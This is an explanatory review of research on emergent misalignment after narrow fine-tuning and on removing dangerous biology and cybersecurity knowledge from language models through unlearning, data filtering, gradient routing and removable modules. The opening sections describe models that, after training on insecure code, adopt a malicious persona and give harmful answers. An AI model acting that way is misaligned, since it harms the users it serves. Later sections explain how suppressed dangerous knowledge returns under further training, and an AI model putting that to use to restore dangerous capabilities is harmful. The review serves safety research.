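Fine-tuning, or further training on a small dataset, can affect a much wider range of behaviour than editing a fact. In 2025, Betley and others trained models to write code with security flaws and found that the models also gave harmful answers to ordinary questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), other researchers have since found it in models of several families and sizes, even when the training could add only a single rank-one matrix to the weights.

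The arithmetic of fine-tuning resembles that of ROME. When a training example gives a layer the input x, a step of gradient descent changes the layer's weights by −ηgxᵀ, where g is the gradient at the layer's output and η is the step size. For another input x′, this shifts the output by −ηg(xᵀx′), so the effect on an unrelated question again depends on how much its representation overlaps with that of the training example. But ordinary fine-tuning has no counterpart to the matrix C, which steers ROME away from directions that many inputs share. If the training data contains only bad code, it does not penalise a change that also affects every other subject.

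*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that how broadly fine-tuning affects a model depends partly on how the model already represented the test questions. Fine-tuning shifted the model's activations in similar ways on the training prompts and on unrelated test questions, and the shifts were more alike where the activations themselves overlapped more. Activations from before the fine-tuning also predicted which questions the model would later answer badly.

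Overlap could be a general property of prompts, though, with no special connection to harmful behaviour. Stronger evidence for a shared mechanism comes from removing weights. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that removing the weights identified as behind misalignment in one harmful domain, then fine-tuning the model on a different harmful domain, often reduced the broad misalignment that followed. The result fits earlier work by Wang and others, who linked emergent misalignment to "persona features", directions in the activations that stand for a kind of character the model can adopt. On this account, training on bad code strengthens a general tendency to act like a malicious character, which then affects other subjects.

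Models fine-tuned on different harmful data also have internal similarities. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranked attention heads by their connection to a direction associated with misaligned answers. Three of the five highest-ranked heads were the same in every fine-tuned model, and activations at these heads in one model could partly replace those in another. This is weaker evidence than the removal of weights, because some heads matter for almost any text a model writes. The overlap would be stronger evidence if those heads did not also rank highly after fine-tuning on harmless data.

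In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but found that it depended heavily on superficial properties of the training data. Earlier studies had reported that a little good data quickly reverses the effect, which would make sense if one shared tendency caused it. Most of that rapid recovery disappeared when Rao and colleagues controlled for the length of the responses. Internal changes that others had proposed as signs of misalignment also did not consistently accompany misaligned behaviour.

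Misalignment is also hard to measure. The same answers can give quite different rates of misalignment depending on which model judges them and what threshold is used. The usual score also doesn't separate malice from a general loss of ability, and a model damaged by fine-tuning may give bad medical advice too. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* therefore pairs each harmful dataset with a harmless one of the same kind and measures ability and coherence alongside misalignment. It treats the reason for the broad effect as an open question, and cites evidence that different fine-tuned models misbehave in different ways, which a single shared tendency would not easily explain.

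Damage and superficial data effects could account for some of the measured misalignment, but they don't readily explain why removing weights found in one harmful domain reduces misalignment from another. A shared mechanism therefore seems likely. It may be a tendency that existed before fine-tuning, as the persona account holds, or a set of weights that the model uses for many kinds of response and that any fine-tuning would alter. These possibilities call for different remedies, because a developer could suppress a malicious persona without much loss, but suppressing weights the model needs for ordinary answers would damage those answers too.

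## Can dangerous knowledge be removed from a trained model without collateral damage?

Editing a fact changes one answer, but dangerous knowledge about biology consists of many facts and skills, most of which build on ordinary biology. For example, understanding how to make a virus more transmissible requires knowing how viruses infect cells.

This overlap in subject matter doesn't have to mean an overlap in mechanism. A model could store its advanced facts about viruses in weights that it never uses for basic biology. It could also use the same attention heads to answer questions about virology and law, although the subjects have little in common.

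Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge and keeps the rest. If the model then gets worse at ordinary virology, the dangerous and ordinary knowledge may share weights. The damage could also occur because the text the developer chose to represent the dangerous knowledge contained a lot of ordinary virology, or because the procedure did nothing to protect ordinary virology.

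*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun et al., 2026) separates two goals that researchers often confuse. Untraining removes the influence of particular training examples, such as one person's records. The ideal result is a model retrained without those examples, which may still answer questions about them correctly if it can generalise from the remaining data. Unlearning, in the paper's stricter sense, removes a whole concept, and the ideal result is a model that never saw any example of it. Removing dangerous knowledge requires unlearning. By that standard, some loss in neighbouring subjects is unavoidable, because a model that had never read the dangerous papers would also have missed the ordinary biology in them.

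### A test for dangerous knowledge

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the standard test of a model's dangerous knowledge, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The published version has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security, down from 4,157 in the first draft.

A public test of weapons knowledge could help an attacker, so the questions cover expert knowledge that leads up to the dangerous material, lies close to it or forms one component of it. To check this proxy, Li and colleagues used 122 biosecurity questions they had judged too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, before and after unlearning. A low score is therefore reasonable evidence that a model can't answer more dangerous questions of the same kind, though a high score doesn't show that it could help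 someone build a weapon.

### How RMU works

The published version also introduced RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which researchers still use as a baseline. It needs a forget set of text about what the model should lose and a retain set of text about what it should keep. For biology, the forget set was the research papers the test questions were based on, and the retain set was Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

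1. Choose a layer of the model and a random direction u.
2. Run the model on the forget set, and penalise the distance between the layer's activations and a fixed multiple of u.
3. Run it on the retain set, and penalise any change from the original model's activations.
4. Adjust the weights of that layer and the two before it to reduce both penalties.

In the notation of Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, slightly simplified, training minimises:

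L = Σ |h(t) − c·u|² + α Σ |h(t) − h₀(t)|²

The first sum runs over tokens in the forget set and the second over tokens in the retain set. The vectors h(t) and h₀(t) are the layer's activations in the new and the original model. The constant c sets how far to push the activations, and α sets how strongly to protect the retain set.

RMU trains a few layers to produce a meaningless vector when the text resembles the forget set, so that later layers receive no useful information. It does this without locating the weights that store the knowledge. An ordinary question about viruses also resembles the forget set, and the loss term that preserves the model's activations on the retain set does little to protect the answer if that set contains hardly any virology.

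### What the average hides

The 2024 draft used an earlier form of the method, called CUT. Its direction was the difference between the activations for "You are a novice at" a topic and "You are an expert at" it, rather than a random direction. Li and colleagues used CUT to remove both biosecurity and cybersecurity knowledge from two models, then tested them on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of school and university subjects. The table shows accuracy in percent, where guessing would score 25.

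| Test | Zephyr 7B, before | After | Yi 34B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biosecurity | 65.5 | 29.3 | 76.3 | 30.9 |
| All of MMLU | 58.5 | 57.0 | 72.9 | 69.0 |
| College biology | 65.3 | 64.6 | 88.2 | 81.9 |
| Virology | 52.4 | 22.9 | 56.6 | 27.7 |
| Computer security | 63.0 | 50.0 | 84.0 | 46.0 |

In *The WMDP Benchmark*, removing dangerous knowledge from Zephyr lowered its accuracy on MMLU's virology questions by 29.5 points, to the level of guessing. Only 166 of MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions are about virology, so this drop lowers the average by about a third of a point. The Center for AI Safety's summary of the paper describes MMLU accuracy as "nearly untouched", which is true of Zephyr's average but not of its virology score.

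Li and colleagues reported the loss in virology and attributed it partly to the retain set. They had collected separate retain sets for biology and computing, but the method worked better with Wikitext, because training on text too similar to the forget set could restore the removed knowledge. The loss therefore doesn't prove that knowledge of dangerous virology shares weights with knowledge of ordinary virology, since the procedure did little to protect the latter.

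They also tried removing harmless subjects from Zephyr. Removing law lowered accuracy on jurisprudence from 71.3% to 32.4%. Removing physics lowered accuracy on physics from 38.8% to 22.2%, but on mathematics only from 34.6% to 33.5%. Physics depends heavily on mathematics, so one subject can build on another without the two being inseparable in the model. However, Zephyr was only slightly better than guessing at mathematics to begin with, so its accuracy could not have fallen much.

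### More recent tests of RMU

Open-ended questions reveal more damage than multiple-choice tests. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) examined the Zephyr model that Li and colleagues had released after applying RMU. Its MMLU accuracy had fallen from 58.5% to 57.4%. Ko and colleagues then wrote harmless questions around keywords from the forget set, leaving out any whose answers were in the forget set. Another language model graded the answers from 1 to 10. On the remaining 105 questions, the average grade fell from 7.8 to 4.5, and 45.7% of the unlearned model's answers got the lowest grade. For example, the model couldn't answer coherently when asked how virology relates to fields such as medicine.

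For a second set of answers, they trained a model to search for questions that would make the unlearned model fail, and kept only the worst failures. Of these answers, 98.7% got the lowest grade, which shows that such questions exist but not how often a user would come across one.

Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, applied RMU to five newer models. For each model, they tried several settings and chose the one that best balanced removing WMDP biosecurity knowledge with retaining virology knowledge. The broader average in this table covers MMLU's biology, virology and non-science questions.

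| Model | WMDP biosecurity, before | After | Broader average, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 64.6 | 28.0 | 63.9 | 56.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73.8 | 33.5 | 75.8 | 69.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 79.2 | 22.9 | 79.7 | 72.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.8 | 37.0 | 71.9 | 51.6 |
| Phi-4 14B | 75.8 | 29.7 | 73.2 | 52.0 |

Qwen2.5 14B kept 91% of its accuracy on the broader average. Lee and colleagues' combined score for forgetting and virology implies that it kept only about two-thirds of its accuracy on virology. Llama and Phi-4 lost about 20 points even on the broader average.

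Removal was also less complete than it appeared from the multiple-choice scores. When Lee and colleagues asked Qwen2.5 14B the WMDP questions without answer options, RMU reduced correct answers from 42.7% to 8.4%. The model nearly always gave a wrong answer rather than refusing. At least one of three AI judges still found usable dangerous detail in 13.8% of its responses, down from 45.0% before RMU.

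Atil and colleagues had less success with RMU. They scored each method by multiplying a measure of forgetting by a measure of retained MMLU knowledge, and RMU hardly changed the score in three of four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One of the three was Qwen2.5 7B, on which Lee and colleagues got much better results, so some of the failures may come from poorly chosen settings. Atil and colleagues' own method scored higher than RMU on three of the four models, but it scored 0.00 on Llama 3.1 8B because MMLU accuracy fell to about the level of guessing.

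Evaluations of unlearning have changed less than the methods. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) still uses Wikitext as the retain set and measures general knowledge by a single MMLU average. Its method beats RMU on that average, but the average could again hide a large loss in one subject.

### Damage without removal

Training a model to refuse dangerous questions can harm its performance on neighbouring subjects, even though the training isn't meant to remove any knowledge. When Lee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 14B this way, the model also refused 97 of the 166 MMLU virology questions.

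Their alternative was to put a special marker before the dangerous sentences in some further training text. They then trained the model to answer dangerous questions after the marker and refuse them without it. Users never get the marker, so the model normally refuses. It refused only 33 of the virology questions, but still scored just 17.9% on WMDP biosecurity.

The model could therefore distinguish most ordinary virology from the dangerous kind, although the two overlapped heavily when Lee and colleagues projected its 5,120-dimensional activations onto two dimensions. In that projection, 43% of the ordinary virology questions fell inside the region that held 90% of the dangerous ones. Groups that overlap in two dimensions can still be easy to separate using all 5,120.

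The marker controls when the model uses its knowledge but leaves the knowledge in place, so it offers no protection once someone has the weights. It does show that some collateral damage comes from training that doesn't specify where the boundary is.

### Does entanglement make the damage worse?

Two domains of knowledge are entangled to the extent that they share structure in a network. Researchers had long assumed that entanglement makes unlearning harder, but they had tested this only by comparing different data or different unlearning methods on the same model. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) varied the model and kept the data and methods the same.

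They trained six language models, each with 254 million parameters, on English Wikipedia. Biology articles, about 3.7% of the text, were the forget set, the material the model should lose. Articles on the related subjects of medicine, chemistry and the environment formed an adjacent set, and everything else was the retain set. The models differed in how much of their training used selective gradient masking, which directs what a model learns from chosen text into a small reserved group of weights. Masking was on for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training. They left the reserved weights in place afterwards and gave the unlearning methods no information about them.

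To check that this reduced entanglement, Wybitul and colleagues averaged each model's final-layer activations over each article, then measured the distance between the biology and retain articles in three ways. More masking increased the distance on all three measures. The largest change came between 40% and 60% masking, dividing the six models into a more entangled group and a less entangled one. The adjacent and retain sets also moved apart, but only a quarter to a third as much, perhaps because articles on medicine contain unlabelled biology.

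They then applied three unlearning methods to every model. The first was RMU, described above. The second, weighted gradient ascent, raises the model's prediction error on biology text while training it to maintain performance on the retain set. The third, weight divergence regularization, trains only on the retain set while pushing the weights away from their original values.

Stronger unlearning does more damage, so Wybitul and colleagues compared the models at the same amount of forgetting. They chose the point where the prediction error on biology had risen by 0.4, which lowers the typical probability of the right token by about a third. The table shows how much more damage unlearning did to the most entangled model than to the least entangled ones.

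| Method | Damage to the retain set | Damage to the adjacent set |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times as much | About 4 times as much |
| RMU | About 4 times as much | No clear difference |
| Weight divergence regularization | About 1.3 times as much | Slightly more |

The evidence is strongest for weighted gradient ascent. For weight divergence regularization, the differences were within the margin of error. RMU did very little damage to retain-set performance in any of the models, so the fourfold difference between them is small in absolute terms. Under RMU, the model with 20% masking also did about as well as the least entangled models.

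All six models were trained on the same articles, so the overlap in subject matter was the same. The difference in damage must come from how each model organised what it learned. This makes the experiment better evidence about mechanism than a drop in virology scores, which could have several causes.

Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that their training may have changed more than entanglement. Localization is an obvious candidate, since the masking also concentrated biology knowledge in a few weights. A removal method might do less damage for that reason, even without information about which weights those are. The experiment also separated biology from everything else, while a developer would need to separate dangerous biology from ordinary biology. The adjacent set comes closer to that problem, but only one method showed a clear benefit on it.

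### Does it help to know where the knowledge is?

Hase and colleagues found that tracing a fact to a layer gives almost no indication of where an edit will work best. In 2025, Hwiyeong Lee and others reached a similar conclusion about unlearning. According to *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026), Lee's team found that success did not depend causally on targeting the parameters that localization methods had picked out. But Guo and others argue in *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) that localization can make unlearning more robust if it follows the model's mechanisms.

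Both could be right if the usual localization methods pick the wrong weights. Researchers can't easily check this, because nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a given fact. Comparing one attribution method with another would only show whether the two agree.

Boglioni and colleagues got around this by choosing the location before the model learned the facts. They continued training two open models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, on text that included the personal details of 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group a random 5% of the weights in most of the model. Training on a group's details could change only that group's weights, while training on ordinary text could change any weight. They then used three groups as the forget set and the other three as the retain set.

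They measured precision as the probability that a randomly chosen weight that held the forget set shows stronger signs of the unlearning than a randomly chosen weight that didn't, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They calculated this score in several ways and used the best result for each unlearning method.

On email addresses in the smaller model, the best ordinary method was SimNPO, which trains the model to make the forgotten answers less likely. It scored 0.515, barely better than chance. A method given the true locations scored 0.915, but a high score was almost guaranteed because it could change only the right weights. SimNPO suppressed the email addresses nearly as well, even though it changed weights almost indiscriminately. Evidently, a model can stop giving an answer without any targeted change to the weights that store it.

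The method with the true locations simply raised the model's error on the forget set and lowered it on the retain set. It still removed the most knowledge of the forget set, kept the other people's details and did little harm to general ability. So if developers could locate knowledge this precisely, removing it would be much easier.

But Boglioni and colleagues built the separation into the model by putting the forget and retain sets in different weights, so their experiment shows that precision helps when knowledge is already separate. They acknowledge that memories in ordinary models may not be very localised, citing Chang and others, who found that attribution picks out largely the same neurons for different memorised texts. An invented email address is also easier to isolate than virology, because little else the model knows depends on it.

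### When removed knowledge returns

Removed knowledge often comes back after further training. Li and colleagues found this for cybersecurity knowledge in 2024 and warned that their method would not stop people from restoring the knowledge in a model with public weights.

One explanation is that unlearning only suppressed the knowledge. In *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) use "behavioral suppression" for blocking an output while leaving the underlying influence potentially recoverable, and they treat removal as a separate outcome that needs its own evidence. The other explanation is that dangerous knowledge shares weights with ordinary biology. An edit that spares ordinary biology has to leave those shared weights largely intact, and the model can then relearn the rest quickly.

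RMU at least partly suppresses dangerous knowledge rather than removing it. According to *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, it mostly works by flooding the residual stream with meaningless activity when a dangerous topic comes up. Counteracting this restored coherent answers and a significant part, but not all, of the dangerous knowledge. Li and colleagues had trained simple classifiers to find the right answers in the activations of their unlearned models, and these did only slightly better than chance. They inferred that the knowledge was not just hidden, but the same kind of disruption could also explain the classifiers' low accuracy.

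*LACUNA* provides cleaner evidence by using invented people. After unlearning, Boglioni and colleagues trained the models on details of other people, and many of the forgotten details returned. The models couldn't have relearned them from the new text, nor could they have worked out the phone and driver's licence numbers from general knowledge, so any of those numbers that returned must still have been in the weights. The method given the true locations allowed the fewest email addresses to return, which suggests that the other methods had left much of the stored information intact. For the phone and licence numbers, SimNPO was as resistant as that method, so imprecise unlearning isn't always easier to reverse.

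There is weaker evidence that removed knowledge returns because it shares weights with other knowledge. Ko and colleagues took a model that had unlearned harmful answers about subjects such as drugs and weapons, and retrained it to answer harmless questions properly. After one version of this retraining, 10% of its answers to the harmful questions became harmful again, and after another, 90% did. The harmful answers may have returned because they rely on the same weights as harmless ones, or because unlearning had broadly suppressed both and the retraining lifted that suppression.

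Suppression therefore explains at least part of the return, and sharing probably contributes in a subject like biology, where a model can rebuild much of what it lost from what it kept. A developer could estimate how much each contributes by giving the same further training to an unlearned model and to one that had never seen the dangerous text. If the unlearned model recovered faster, some of the knowledge had survived. If both learned quickly, they would be relying mostly on ordinary biology. To decide when to stop unlearning, Wybitul and colleagues trained a model without biology text, but they measured only the damage, so it is still unknown whether biology returns faster in their more entangled models.

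## Can a model be trained so that dangerous knowledge is separable?

Unlearning starts with a trained model, in which dangerous and ordinary knowledge may already share weights. Developers who control the training can act earlier, either by leaving dangerous text out or by controlling which weights learn from it and deleting those weights afterwards.

Leaving the text out is the natural yardstick, because unlearning aims for a model that behaves as if it had never read it.

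### Filtering documents

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without data filtering. They had a language model extract 6,178 technical terms from the papers behind the WMDP biosecurity questions, and flagged every document containing at least two of them. The strong filter removed all flagged documents, which were 8% of the documents in the main training phase and 9% in the final phase. The weak filter differed only in the final phase, where a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents and removed 5% of the total. Filtering used less than 1% of the training compute.

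The table shows accuracy in percent. Guessing would score 25 on the two WMDP tests.

| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biosecurity, multiple choice | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| WMDP biosecurity, options not shown | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1 | 55.5 | 57.9 |

The multiple-choice scores leave out the almost one-third of questions that other models could answer from the options alone. When the options weren't shown, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. But the unfiltered model didn't have much dangerous knowledge either, so there was little for the filter to remove.

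General ability hardly changed, but these averages are a weak measure of how well the model knows ordinary biology. The list of terms caught 98% of the dangerous documents in one test set, but 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless. The list includes "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine", so the strong filter must also have removed a lot of ordinary biology. Only four of MMLU's 57 subjects are close enough to the filtered text for their scores to reflect the loss.

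The filtered models also resisted relearning during further training on 300 million tokens of related papers, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood.

### Filtering tokens

Filtering by document is imprecise because a model could learn dangerous facts from a few sentences in an otherwise harmless document, just as GPT-2 learned some French from phrases quoted in English documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore filtered individual tokens. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology, which is closer to the problem developers face than removing biology and keeping everything else.

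A classifier marked the medical tokens in each document. In one version, the model still read these tokens but did not learn to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaced them.

Rathi and Radford measured the effect of filtering as a compute slowdown. With placeholders, their largest model (1.8 billion parameters) predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. Filtering whole documents produced a slowdown of about 30-fold. The slowdown grew with model size under both methods.

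After token filtering, the model scored near chance on two medical exams. It lost a little accuracy on biology and none on other subjects. But when Rathi and Radford added random labelling errors, even a small increase made the filter much less effective. Lowering the threshold for removing tokens can compensate, but it also makes the model worse at everything else.

### Controlling which weights learn

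Filtering produces one model with one set of abilities, so a vaccine laboratory would need a separate model that was trained on virology. Filtering also requires developers to find nearly all the dangerous text. Gradient routing, which Alex Cloud and others introduced in 2024, addresses both problems. The model trains on all the text, but text from a chosen domain can change only a designated set of weights.

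Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed the version called selective gradient masking, which Wybitul and colleagues later used to vary entanglement. To make biology removable, it works like this:

1. Reserve a small part of every layer for biology. In a model trained on Wikipedia, this was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons.
2. On text labelled as biology, run the whole model and calculate all the gradients, but set those for the unreserved weights to zero. Only the reserved weights change.
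3. On text confidently labelled as something else, switch the reserved part off, so that the other weights learn to work without it.
4. On text with no clear label, train the whole model normally.
5. After training, set the reserved weights to zero.

In practice, most of what the model learns from unlabelled biology text in step 4 ends up in the reserved part, although the text could also train the unreserved weights. This effect is called absorption. A gradient step changes the weights leading out of a neuron in proportion to the neuron's activation. Once labelled articles have trained the reserved neurons to respond to biology, an unlabelled biology article activates them strongly, so their outgoing weights change a lot. The reserved neurons also already predict part of the article, which leaves less error for the other weights to correct.

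Shilov and colleagues tested absorption by trying to remove Spanish from a small model trained on English and Spanish children's stories. With masking off, Spanish text changed the reserved weights much more, relative to their size, than the unreserved ones. Both languages still updated the unreserved weights by similar amounts, so update size can't be the whole explanation.

They also measured how much knowledge leaked into the weights they kept. In one run, they left 20% of the Spanish text (about 144 million tokens) unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. If a filter had missed the same text, the model would have learned from all of it. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

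Spanish and English are easy to separate, since Armstrong and colleagues found that ordinary models also separate languages much better than subjects. The Wikipedia model is a harder test. Shilov and colleagues compared masking with two filters, one that removed biology articles and a stricter one that also removed medicine, chemistry and the environment. When the models had the same error on general topics, the masked model was worse at biology than either filtered model. Articles with other labels often contain some biology, and absorption may have kept much of it out of the unreserved weights.

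Training with masking took 5% to 6% more compute to reach the same general performance. On neighbouring subjects, the model trained with masking did worse than the one with the looser filter but better than the one with the strict filter. Both it and the strictly filtered model had to be retrained on about 92 million tokens of biology to catch up with an unfiltered model, compared with 13 million after RMU.

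### A removable module for each domain

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several domains at once. Their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), adds small extra MLPs to every MLP block, one for each dual-use domain (a domain with both beneficial and harmful uses). The block's output is a sum:

output = core(x) + m(1)·module 1(x) + m(2)·module 2(x) + …

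Each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. When the model trains on virology, only the core and the virology module are on. Training always updates the module but updates the core only some of the time, about half in the main experiment. On general text, training always updates the core, and a random module is sometimes on so that the core works with or without it. With four modules, a developer can choose among 16 combinations of abilities after a single training run.

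Roland and colleagues report results as a compute ratio:

compute ratio = steps the baseline needed to reach the model's loss / steps in the baseline's whole training

The baseline is an ordinary model trained on all the data. Suppose it trains for 100,000 steps, reaching a virology loss of 2.3 at step 40,000 and 2.0 at the end. Another model with a virology loss of 2.3 then has a compute ratio of 0.4, because the baseline reached that loss after 40% of its training. Ideally, the ratio is near 1 for domains the developer wants to keep and as low as possible for the others.

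Loss falls quickly at first and then slowly, so a moderate ratio can mean a small difference in ability, and 0.4 should not be read as 40% of the knowledge. For example, if loss were inversely proportional to the tenth root of the number of steps, a ratio of 0.6 would mean only 5% more loss than the baseline.

In a small test on children's stories, GRAM scored an average of 0.95 on the topics it kept, and separately filtered models scored 0.96. On one removed topic, the scores were 0.61 and 0.65. The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters, trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million from each of four domains: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. GRAM again came close to filtering on both the kept and the removed domains. GRAM needed one training run and at most 10% more active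 MLP parameters, while filtering needed five runs.

Roland and colleagues also tried a simpler method. They trained a model on general text only, then taught it each domain through a separate, detachable LoRA adapter. This worked about as well as GRAM when every text had a correct label and only one adapter was attached. With all four attached, performance fell in every domain, while GRAM's modules could be combined without losing performance.

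GRAM had its largest advantage when Roland and colleagues removed half of the labels. Filtering and LoRA had to treat unlabelled text as general text, and both ended with a compute ratio of 0.85 on the domains they were supposed to remove. GRAM kept all its modules on for unlabelled text and reached 0.60. Absorption would explain this, though the researchers haven't tested it directly. They also removed the labels at random, but real classifiers tend to miss particular kinds of text, such as dangerous material in an unusual format. A module may absorb less of the text that doesn't resemble any labelled example.

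The evidence that GRAM resists relearning is weaker than the evidence for data filtering. GRAM resisted further training about as well as filtering did, but the test used only about half a million tokens.

Roland and colleagues also trained models at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, this time keeping only virology. As the models grew, GRAM, LoRA and filtering all removed the other domains more effectively, measured by compute ratio. This is probably because a small model improves on nuclear physics mostly by getting better at English, which it can learn from any text. A larger model learns more of the physics itself, and it can't learn that from general text.

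This trend calls for caution because the two largest sizes had only one run each, and GRAM's virology score at 5 billion parameters was unexpectedly high, which Roland and colleagues attribute to their settings. The trend is also relative, since the compute ratio compares each model with a baseline of the same size. They point out that the larger models were still better at the removed domains than the smaller ones in absolute terms.

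### Do experts specialise by themselves?

Many recent models already have parts that a developer could remove. A mixture-of-experts model replaces each MLP block with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, has 256 experts in each of its 40 layers, and each layer's router selects eight per token. If one expert contained all of the model's virology knowledge, a developer could easily remove that knowledge by deleting the expert.

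Ordinary experts don't specialise that neatly. Roland and colleagues cite Xue and others (2024) for the finding that routers do not reliably separate domains. They also cite Golechha and others (2025), who trained networks to form clusters with few connections between them. The circuits became smaller, but the clusters did not specialise more by task.

Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) show in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* that experts specialise to some degree. In every layer of three models, they found the eight experts used most for biology papers relative to general text, and added a copy of each. Before any training, the copies received 17% to 27% of the router's weight on biology papers, compared with the 3% to 6% they would have received if the router had weighted all experts equally. But Jin and colleagues say that switching off the original experts would severely damage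 general ability, so these experts seem to do other work as well.

### Moving knowledge in a finished model

The copies are the starting point of Jin and colleagues' method, REX, which makes dangerous knowledge removable after ordinary training:

1. Copy the experts that dangerous text favours, and weaken the originals.
2. Train on dangerous text so that it changes only the copies, and on general text, with the copies disabled, so that it changes only the original experts. At the same time, train the router to send dangerous text to the copies and other text elsewhere.
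3. Remove the copies.
4. Apply a light version of RMU to suppress what remains.

The published summary of the results on Qwen3.5 is that removing the new experts lowers WMDP biosecurity accuracy by 48.4 points and MMLU by less than 3. The stages, in percent, give a more complicated picture:

| Version of Qwen3.5 | WMDP biosecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2 | 82.4 |
| After step 2, new experts in place | 81.8 | 80.4 |
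| After step 3, new experts removed | 62.9 | 78.6 |
| After step 4, RMU applied | 32.4 | 77.2 |
| New experts put back after step 4 | 80.8 | 80.1 |
| RMU applied to the original model instead | 41.6 | 81.8 |

The 48.4 points are the difference between the cleaned-up model with and without its new experts. MMLU fell by 5.2 points compared with the original model. Before the cleanup, removing the experts lowered WMDP by only 18.9 points, about a third of the model's margin over guessing.

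Jin and colleagues argue that the new experts must hold the knowledge, because putting them back raises the score to 80.8%. But the model still scored 62.9% without them before the cleanup, so much of the knowledge was elsewhere. The cleanup changed weights in only three early layers, and putting the new experts back there may just let biology text bypass the disruption.

The results of further training support this reading. Jin and colleagues trained the cleaned-up model on ordinary instructions that excluded the life sciences, and its WMDP score rose from 32.4% to 63.0%, almost the same as before the cleanup. The same happened in a second model, Intern-S2. In the third, Gemma 4, the score also rose a lot but stayed well below its earlier level. In two of the three models, further training undid the cleanup but left the effect of removing the experts intact.

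With REX, the developer can address this problem by putting the new experts back before further training and removing them again before release. Qwen3.5 then ends at 42.8%. RMU alone, in the version that Jin and colleagues tuned as a baseline, ended at 78.3% after the same training. But people who retrain the released model don't have the removed experts, so 63.0% is probably the better guide to their results, and it is still an improvement over RMU.

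Accuracy on ordinary biology fell by more than the MMLU average did. Qwen3.5 dropped from 86.9% to 66.9% on ten biology and health subjects, while its average on the other subjects dropped from 81.7% to 79.0%. Intern-S2 scored 85.8% on the same ten subjects after RMU was applied without moving any knowledge, but 68.2% after the full method. Moving knowledge into new experts and removing them therefore caused most of this damage. The training treated whole papers as dangerous, so any ordinary biology in them probably moved into the new experts too.

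### Was the knowledge separate to begin with?

These methods show that developers can impose a separation between domains with modest trade-offs, not that networks separate domains on their own. In Wybitul and colleagues' experiment, models trained with less masking were generally more entangled. If ordinary training separated biology by itself, masking would have changed little.

Success at filtering shows that a model can learn general skills without reading much virology. It doesn't show that ordinary models store domains separately, because a model that does read virology may store that knowledge in weights it also uses for other subjects.

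Absorption is the best counterargument. Once a few labelled examples have taught one part of the network about biology, the network tends to store later biology knowledge there too, even without labels. Something similar could happen in ordinary training, with chance differences in the initial weights determining where knowledge goes. But nothing would make the resulting groups match the boundary a developer cares about, and evidence from the experts in ordinary mixture-of-experts models suggests that they usually don't.

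### Knowledge that may be too entangled

Most of these experiments separate a whole field from everything else. GRAM's virology module learned from virology papers in general, so deleting it also removes virology that vaccine researchers need. Roland and colleagues would solve this by giving trusted users a version with the module on. That controls who gets the knowledge, but it doesn't separate dangerous virology from ordinary virology. The closest attempts at a finer boundary are the removal of medicine from models that kept biology, which also removed a little biology, and REX, which caused large losses.

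Some dangerous capabilities may be inseparable from harmless ones. A programmer who can recognise a security flaw can use that skill to repair the program or to attack it. Code that teaches one use also teaches the other, so no way of labelling it would produce a model that could repair programs but not attack them. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a summary of the GRAM research, acknowledges that some capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

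Removing a tendency from a model is a different problem from removing knowledge. Other researchers have filtered toxic text out of training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate into harmful behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts because a model can learn them only from a small set of documents. A model needs no special knowledge, however, to be rude or compliant.

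Even after dangerous knowledge is cleanly removed, a model can still learn it from the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues put a relevant passage in the prompt, their filtered models answered questions about it well. This requires only general reading and reasoning skills, which no filter can remove without making the model useless.

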